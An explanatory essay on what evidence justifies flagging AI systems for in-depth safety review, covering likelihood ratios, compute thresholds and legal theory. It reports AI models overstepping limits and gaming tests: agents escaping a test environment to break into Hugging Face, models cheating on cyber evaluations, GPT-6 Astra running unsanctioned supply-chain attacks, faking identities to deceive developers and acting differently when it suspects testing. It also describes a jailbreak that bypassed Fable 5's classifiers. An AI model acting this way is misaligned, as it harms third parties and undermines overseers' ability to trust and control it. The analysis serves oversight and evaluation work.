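# What evidence justifies flagging an AI system for in-depth safety review

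## What does it mean to flag an AI system for in-depth review?

Flagging an AI system means marking it for closer examination. A flag may be a formal decision by an agency or only a signal, such as an odd test result, and it is not a finding that the system is unsafe. In-depth safety review is too slow and expensive to give every system, so someone has to choose which ones get it, much as a clinic uses a cheap blood test to decide which few patients to send for a scan. Frequent releases make the choice harder. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, while a serious review can take months.

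### Model or system

A *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. A *system* is the model plus everything a developer builds around it: standing instructions, filters that block harmful requests or answers, tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because it combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

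Anyone who raises a flag has to say whether it concerns the model or the system built around it, because one can have a fault that the other lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm once scaffolding chains its answers into a long series of actions. A model with worrying abilities, or a tendency to deceive users, may pose little risk behind strong controls. A reviewer who receives only the bare model could clear it and miss a fault that appears when the model gets access to a user's files.

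Systems can also change while their underlying models stay the same. A developer can switch on a new tool, loosen a filter or route some users to a different model, and any of these may alter the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Companies also run many variants at once, including previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A useful flag therefore specifies the product, version and configuration.

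The cost of a review also depends on what it examines. Gomez and colleagues rate checks on models as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases. They also expect the findings to become outdated fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block). Checks on the surrounding system, such as its logging and access controls, need fewer AI specialists and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues assigned these ratings of low, medium or high by judgement rather than measurement.

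### Screening, then in-depth review

Selection normally has two stages. *Screening* is a set of quick checks applied to many systems to decide which deserve closer examination. *In-depth review* is a labor-intensive examination of one system by specialists, often with access that ordinary users lack. A system often moves to the second stage when it reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability, fixed in advance, at which further review or safeguards are due.

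A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, follows this pattern for hacking ability. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that meets its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This objection concerns the first stage, where a mistake affects which models reach the second.

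Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how deeply a reviewer examines an AI system. A review at the lowest level lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The reviewer queries several versions of the model, reads its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) and can turn safety filters on and off. The second level takes at least months and adds partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and interviews with staff. Reviewers at this level also rerun some of the developer's own tests to check that they happened as described. The third level is a multiyear engagement with full access to every model, and the fourth is continuous checking designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditor. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. At the end of 2025,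 practice mostly fell short of the first level because most evaluators had only the access available to the public.

Reviewers benefit from access to a version without safeguards because a filter can hide an ability that a jailbreak would later expose. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within NIST. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with five large developers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

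By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not yet been released. That number gives only a rough idea of scale, because it combines tests from before and after release and NIST did not give the length or depth of any of them. Outsiders have had trouble getting these details. On 30 June, the Office of Senator Ted Budd announced a letter urging CAISI to start publishing its evaluations again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

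Most of the money for in-depth review goes on people. IFP, a US think tank that argues for a larger CAISI, puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget of about $15 million would pay for about 43 experts. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million to do everything the government has assigned to it. In that estimate, computing power costs only 8% as much as staff and overheads. Reviews need so much labour because a benchmark score alone can mislead. Evaluators have to try different scaffolding to find the best a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, brute-forced it, or failed only because the question was flawed.

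Even a serious incident does not guarantee a thorough examination. In July 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

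### What access, data and compute add

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access, data and compute each contribute to what an audit finds. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task from whatever the auditor can see. They varied access (from the model's final output, through its raw scores, to its internal layers), data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the probe), and recorded how well the probe did at each combination. How much each resource contributed depended heavily on the task.

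The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which runs from 0 to 1. Across 1,650 small classifiers, extra queries reduced the error in this estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is roughly what one would expect, since a fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which are already visible.

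The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or amount of compute. Performance improved only as the auditor could also see the raw scores and internal layers. With that access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

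The third task is the closest to worries about advanced AI. The probes had to detect lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the models' internals. It was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a single internal layer. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts it was 0.98, and adding more layers barely improved it.

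In these experiments, a modest amount of internal access helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. However, the probes were trained only on lies that the models told under instruction. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and maximum data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance on two of the models. Extra training data often made this worse, plausibly because the probe fitted more tightly to the kind of lie it was trained on.

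I would not carry the exact numbers over to real reviews.

Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers with five input features, the third used benchmark data, and Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, which a real reviewer would not. The pattern is still useful for flagging, because a flag that names the suspected fault lets a reviewer ask for the right resources, such as a large query budget for suspected bias or some access to the system's internals for suspected deception. A clean result from a lie detector rules out, at best, the kinds of lie it has learned to recognise.

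### Evidence about the system and evidence about its kind

Two kinds of claim can support a flag: "this system did X in a test" and "systems of this kind have done X". If a coding agent deletes the log of its own actions during a trial, the deletion is a candidate for *system-specific evidence*, which is evidence that would be less likely if the system were like its peers. If the agent has done nothing unusual but several earlier agents from the same developer deleted their logs, the earlier deletions are *population-level evidence*, which concerns a group and applies to the new agent only because it belongs to that group.

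A *reference class* is a group whose record a reviewer uses to estimate the risk of one of its members. Any system belongs to many such groups (all coding agents, all models from one developer, all models above some amount of training compute), and their records may differ a lot. An *anomaly* is a test result or behaviour that differs from what people expected of the system or see in comparable systems.

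A few terms from medical testing and statistics help in judging how much either sort of evidence is worth:

- The *base rate* is the share of systems in a group that have the fault, before any test. If 5 systems in 100 have it, the base rate is 5%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty systems that a test flags. A test with 80% sensitivity misses one faulty system in five.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of sound systems that the same test flags.
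- *Predictive value* is the share of flagged systems that are in fact faulty. It depends on the base rate as well as on the test, so a good test can still produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare.
- The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if the system has the fault than if it does not. If a test flags 80% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 8.

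All of these figures assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as it would in use. That assumption may fail if the model has *test awareness*, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A screening test's true sensitivity would then be lower than its designers measured.

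### Who flags, and who pays for mistakes

Developers are usually the first to be able to flag a model because they have it before anyone else. In 2025, several of them released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers also have a commercial interest in releasing on time, which is the standard argument for involving other parties. Government testers such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can examine models before release, but CAISI does so by agreement with the developer. Regulators act under legal powers, and the law determines what they need before opening a review. Outside researchers can publish what they find through ordinary access, but they generally cannot make anyone follow up.

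The body that tests an AI system may be separate from the one that makes the decision, even within the same government. The US Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally decided to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have run its own tests only days earlier, and they had little influence on the outcome.

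Whoever decides which systems to flag can make two errors. The first is to flag a sound system. This mostly burdens the developer, which faces delays, loses staff time and risks exposing trade secrets, while its customers wait longer. Specialists who spend three months reviewing a sound system also can't examine another one during that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies submit to review, the responsible ones end up at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to the weakest.

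The other error is to pass over a faulty system, which mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as users or the targets of a cyberattack. The developer may also face lawsuits or lose trust, but usually after the damage has occurred. Other companies can suffer too. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 as a high-profile failure that set back a whole industry, including firms with safer products.

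## What makes a piece of evidence specific to one system?

Evidence is specific to one system if it is more likely to appear when that system is worse than its peers than when it is like them. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a chatbot is unusually helpful to hackers, and the only evidence is that it explained how a famous computer virus from the 1990s worked. Any ordinary chatbot would explain that too, so the answer gives no reason to flag this one, though it might be a reason to worry about chatbots in general.

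### The comparison test

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this comparison. Its top half is the probability of the evidence if the system is worse than its peers, and its bottom half is the probability if the system is like them. A reviewer then updates by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

If 5 systems in 100 have the suspected fault, the odds start at 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. A ratio of 1.5 raises the probability only to about 7%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it at 5%, however alarming the evidence looks. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability.

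Most reports about AI systems describe something worrying that someone got a model to do, but not how often comparable systems do the same. Finding out means trying the same thing on those systems, which usually takes far fewer resources than an in-depth review. The result depends on which systems count as comparable (the reference class problem). It also depends on the suspected fault, because the same behavior can be much more likely in systems with one fault than in systems without it, but about equally likely with or without another fault.

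A system can have a ratio near 1 and still have a problem. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested trying to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's rate of 11.4% looks ordinary next to the others, but a tester who had looked only at that model might have flagged it as a problem. The cheating is a good reason to examine all five models or change the tests, but not to single out GPT-5.5.

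### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's models because of a finding that nobody had yet publicly compared with results from other models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

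Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Bessent therefore heard about a problem with Fable 5 and a concern that applied to every frontier model in the same conversation.

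The government responded within a day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An export-control directive followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

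Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, and the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

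### What the Amazon report was evidence of

The report could support two different suspicions about Fable 5, and they come out very differently under the comparison test.

One suspicion is that the bypass had exposed unusual hacking ability. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an ordinary model is about as likely to produce the demonstration as an unusually able one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A reviewer who thought there was a 5% chance that the bypass had exposed unusual ability should still think so after reading the report.

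The other suspicion is that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, and other models' abilities are irrelevant to it. The researchers got past the safeguards, which would be very unlikely if there were no gap, so the likelihood ratio is high. According to Axios' source, Anthropic initially told officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in its safety systems. In a later post, the company called the behaviour a "borderline case" within the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block out of caution. But there was something to fix, since Anthropic trained a classifier to stop the behaviour.

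The size of the gap is harder to judge. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones that unlock a range of dangerous behaviour. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. A minor jailbreak is therefore only weak evidence of a serious weakness. If researchers would find a minor jailbreak in 90% of systems with a serious weakness and in 60% of systems without one (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

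Fable 5 fell short of its own specification, but its safeguards were no worse than those of its peers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. Even so, a safeguard failure matters more in a more capable model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 has the same model underneath.

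That gives the government its best argument for a flag. It already had evidence of unusual ability from other sources, and the Amazon report added evidence that the protections around that ability could be bypassed. Together they justified asking whether the same bypass would give users access to anything that only a Mythos-class model can do. Reviewers could have tried to answer that by testing the bypass on harder problems.

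A ratio near 1 for unusual ability seems likely to me, but mostly on the word of Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. The company had filed paperwork to sell shares to the public and badly wanted its product back. It named eight of the models in its comparison, from three developers, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the work. However, its post omits the number of attempts and the amount of guidance each model received, which matters because pointing a weaker model at the right piece of code gives away much of the answer. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's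 account of CAISI's view.

### The government's reasons

The directive did not make clear which suspicion the government was acting on. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The public learned the rest of the government's case from the press, which reported several versions of it.

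Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, a claim Anthropic disputes with its comparison. An administration official gave Axios a different reason for treating the company alone as a threat: other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This reason does compare Mythos with its peers, and it would support reviewing any model at Mythos level. But it was as true on 9 June as on 12 June, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and nobody objected.

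David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, emphasized Anthropic's response. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks alleged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Such a refusal may be a reason to doubt that a developer will handle the next problem well, but it is poor evidence that the present problem is serious, because developers presumably dismiss trivial findings more readily than serious ones.

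Albergotti's source gave another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls over a similar concern a couple of weeks earlier. This evidence is specific to Mythos, but it concerns who could access the model rather than how the model or its safeguards behave. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report may have been more the trigger for the decision than the reason for it.

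These reasons call for different reviews. Suspected foreign access calls for an audit of customer lists and logs, while a hole in the safeguards calls for adversarial testing. A reviewer investigating one problem would learn little about the other. Because the letter did not specify a fault, Anthropic could not show that it had fixed the right one, and outsiders could not check whether the evidence fitted the action. Chatham House, in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), described the episode as part of "recurring flip-flopping" over how the US controls frontier AI.

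### Scoring a jailbreak

Governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. After the suspension Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft has four criteria:

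- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In the fuller draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they may not lower it.

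Capability gain is scored first because a score of zero ends the scoring, and the finding then counts as merely informational. The criterion is similar to the comparison test because it measures what the jailbroken model offers beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have scored high, on the assumption that no other tool could find it then. A model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner now detects it.

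The Amazon finding would presumably also score zero, based on Anthropic's account of its own tests. Anthropic wrote the rule after the event, which is a reason for others to check it, but the rule is a sensible measure of immediate harm.

It has two weaknesses as a guide to review. First, the baseline rises as models improve. If several developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can get from the others, so each finding looks minor while the total danger grows. Second, an assessor who stops when capability gain is zero ignores evidence about the safeguards. A bypass that has so far unlocked only routine output may also work on more harmful requests. Assessing breadth would reveal this, but the assessor stops before reaching that criterion.

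The wider question of when governments should step in also remained open. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk in October 2026, which would cover "model control and accountability" among other topics.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and compared it with two other models. The institute gave Astra simulated security exercises with defined targets and watched for attacks on anything else, particularly supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September 2026. Astra completed a supply-chain attack without being asked in 29.2% of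 runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

The strength of this comparison depends on the number of runs behind the percentages, which Help Net Security does not report. If AISI ran both models equally often, these figures require at least 48 runs of each. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3, and those results are up to about 100 times more likely if the models have different underlying rates than if they share one. More runs would raise this ratio, but it would be lower if many of the runs repeated the same few exercises, because those runs would not be independent.

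In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that in AISI's earlier test, Astra pursued supply chain attacks in 60 of 499 samples (about 12%) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. It did so in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet use. That one sentence in the instructions made about a thirtyfold difference, larger than the gap between Astra and Sol. Comparing one model's results under loose instructions with another's under strict ones would therefore be worthless.

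The September test also had artificial conditions. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have nudged the model towards unusual routes. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. These conditions make the 29.2% a less reliable guide to ordinary use, but they can't explain the gap between the models if all the models faced the same conditions.

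Some of Sol's lower rate may reflect attacks that it began but could not finish, because it is a much weaker hacker than Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI says Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, including creating fake identities to deceive developers. Counting attempts as well as completions would help separate willingness from ability.

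The two models could also differ in test awareness. Astra frequently recognised that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, while Sol believed the exercise was real, then the difference in their results reflects what each model noticed more than how each would behave outside a test. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results.

OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found more misbehaviour in Sol than in Astra. The company says Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one evaluation and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 73 flags for more serious misbehaviour against Sol and 34 against Astra. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. A reviewer who had only these figures would choose to examine Sol.

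I don't think the two sets of results contradict each other, because they cover different situations. AISI's result supports flagging Astra specifically for being more likely than its predecessors to complete an attack on outside software when it works on hard security tasks with its classifiers off. That is a good reason for specialists to examine how the model handles limits when it gets stuck. The result does not show that Astra is worse behaved in general, or that the public version, with its safeguards on, would carry out such an attack.

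### Why courts hesitate over statistics

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether facts about a group can justify a verdict against one of its members. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. With no tickets or witnesses to show who paid, the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay, because the same argument would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

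The comparison test explains part of the unease. The headcount would be the same whether A gatecrashed or paid, so it does not distinguish him from the person in the next seat. Cohen concluded more broadly that legal proof does not rest on ordinary probability at all. In his view, evidence gains force by ruling out rival explanations, and the headcount does not rule out that A paid.

Evidence with a high likelihood ratio can still leave some unease. Suppose A has mud on his boots, and mud is eight times as common among gatecrashers as among people who paid. If he picked it up in the field behind the fence, it looks like proper evidence against him. But the mud may be more common among gatecrashers only because farm workers, who often have muddy boots, also often climbed the fence that day. The court would then be holding A liable for resembling other people, even though the ratio is still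 8.

In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against a particular person must have an appropriate causal connection to what that person supposedly did. A witness says she saw A on the fence because A was on the fence, whereas the headcount has no such connection to A. For an AI system, a log of its behaviour in a test easily meets this requirement, since whatever disposition the model has helped to produce the behaviour. The record of its developer's earlier models meets it less easily. Training compute is hard to classify because Thomson also allows evidence that helps to cause the fact in question, as a motive helps to cause a crime, and more compute does help to make a model capable. Her distinction between individualised and statistical evidence therefore does not exactly match the distinction between facts about a system and facts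 about its class, and a lot depends on which causal connections count as "appropriate".

In "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher replaced causation with a counterfactual test. They asked whether the court would still have had this evidence against A if he had paid. It would still have had the headcount, so the headcount does not track what A did, but it probably would not have had an honest eyewitness's testimony against him. They call this property "sensitivity", but "tracking" is a safer word because sensitivity is easy to confuse with the sensitivity of a test.

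Tracking gives the same answers as the likelihood ratio for Fable 5. Amazon's exploit demonstration did not track unusual ability, because Amazon would still have had it if the bypass had exposed only ordinary abilities. The demonstration did track a gap in the safeguards, since the researchers could not have produced it without one.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher thought that courts should value this property because of incentives, not for its own sake. If courts make people pay based on a headcount, a spectator who buys a ticket is almost as likely to lose a lawsuit as one who climbs the fence, so the law gives people little reason to buy a ticket.

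### Do the same reasons count against investigating?

Cohen's and Thomson's requirements mostly do not apply to flagging a system, because the kind of evidence they demand comes from an investigation. Cohen wants evidence that rules out innocent explanations, but a reviewer can hardly be required to have ruled them out before starting to look. Thomson objects to declaring that a particular person climbed a fence without evidence connecting him to it, whereas a reviewer who flags a system claims only that it deserves a closer look.

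The incentive argument still partly holds. Suppose a review costs a developer 1 unit, a blocked release costs 20, and reviews catch 80% of faulty systems. If a regulator blocks a whole class of systems on statistics alone, careful and careless developers each lose 20. If it sends the whole class to review instead, a careful developer pays 1 and a careless one pays 17 on average (1 for the review plus 80% of 20). Developers still have a reason to be careful, because the final decision depends on their own system, but even the most careful developer must pay for the review. These numbers are invented and assume that reviews never fail a sound system, but careful developers would still pay less than careless ones if reviews made a fair number of mistakes.

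That reply works only while a review does much less harm than a penalty. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks while officials and Anthropic worked out how serious the problem was. While an investigation keeps a product from every customer, it is hard to distinguish from a punishment. The Amazon report was enough to justify urgent testing of the safeguards, but a suspension needed more evidence, such as a sign that the bypass gave access to abilities that other models lacked. The government could reply that it had no time to find out, because an attacker might use the bypass first and no later decision would undo the damage. This is a serious argument for a short precautionary pause, but it would have been stronger if the letter had named the danger and the conditions for ending the pause.

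Grounds for investigating a group are also different from grounds for singling out one of its members. American police law makes a similar distinction. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court required officers to point to specific facts before stopping and frisking a person, but in *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990) it allowed sobriety checkpoints that stop every driver. A guard at Cohen's rodeo is in a similar position. Because half the crowd hasn't paid, he could reasonably question everyone or choose people at random, but the headcount gives him no reason to single out A.

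## How much does a system's class tell a reviewer?

A reviewer can judge how common a fault is in a system's class only if someone has checked enough similar systems for it, and nobody has done this for most classes of AI system. Regulators and testers still use class traits because they can observe them before running any tests. The main traits are the computing power used in training, descent from another model, and the developer's country.

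### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider must then evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

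The presumption can apply before the model exists, and therefore before any benchmark could be run on it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Good safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as proof that the model lacks it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

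The presumption weakens over time. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. A new model just above 10^25 operations is therefore likely to be further behind the frontier each year.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Four describe how the developer built the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, and types of input and output. Only one covers how the model performs, including its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models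 behind AI agents. The other two criteria concern reach, which affects how much damage a fault does but not how likely it is. The Act presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU presumption but not count as a frontier model in California. Neither number marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous.

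Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Revenue may be a fair guide to which companies can afford to comply, but two companies could train identical models and have very different duties.

### For and against compute thresholds

Compute is a reasonable guide to ability because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to count and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could make a model look weak by training it to do badly on a benchmark, but staying below 10^25 operations requires training with less compute, which normally makes the model less capable.

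Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her argument in a version for policymakers, points out that better data, new architectures and fine-tuning can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Cohere sells language models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them.

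One of its examples is that Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, Llama-3 8B used about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. The example shows that compute is a poor way to rank models whose compute differs by a factor of five. But both models are below the EU threshold, and the example doesn't show that the threshold would have missed a dangerous model.

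Hooker's broader argument has held up better. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), a model that took 10^25 operations today could be matched with about 10^24 in two years, well below the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes shortcuts available now. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

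Brundage and colleagues give two further reasons why the compute used in pre-training has become a worse guide. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, but developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and on giving a finished model more computing time for each answer.

Reinforcement learning is a smaller problem for the existing laws than it sounds. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts it towards the law's threshold, and the EU counts training meant to enhance a model's abilities before release. The laws do leave a gap for computation at run time. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes obligations based on it.

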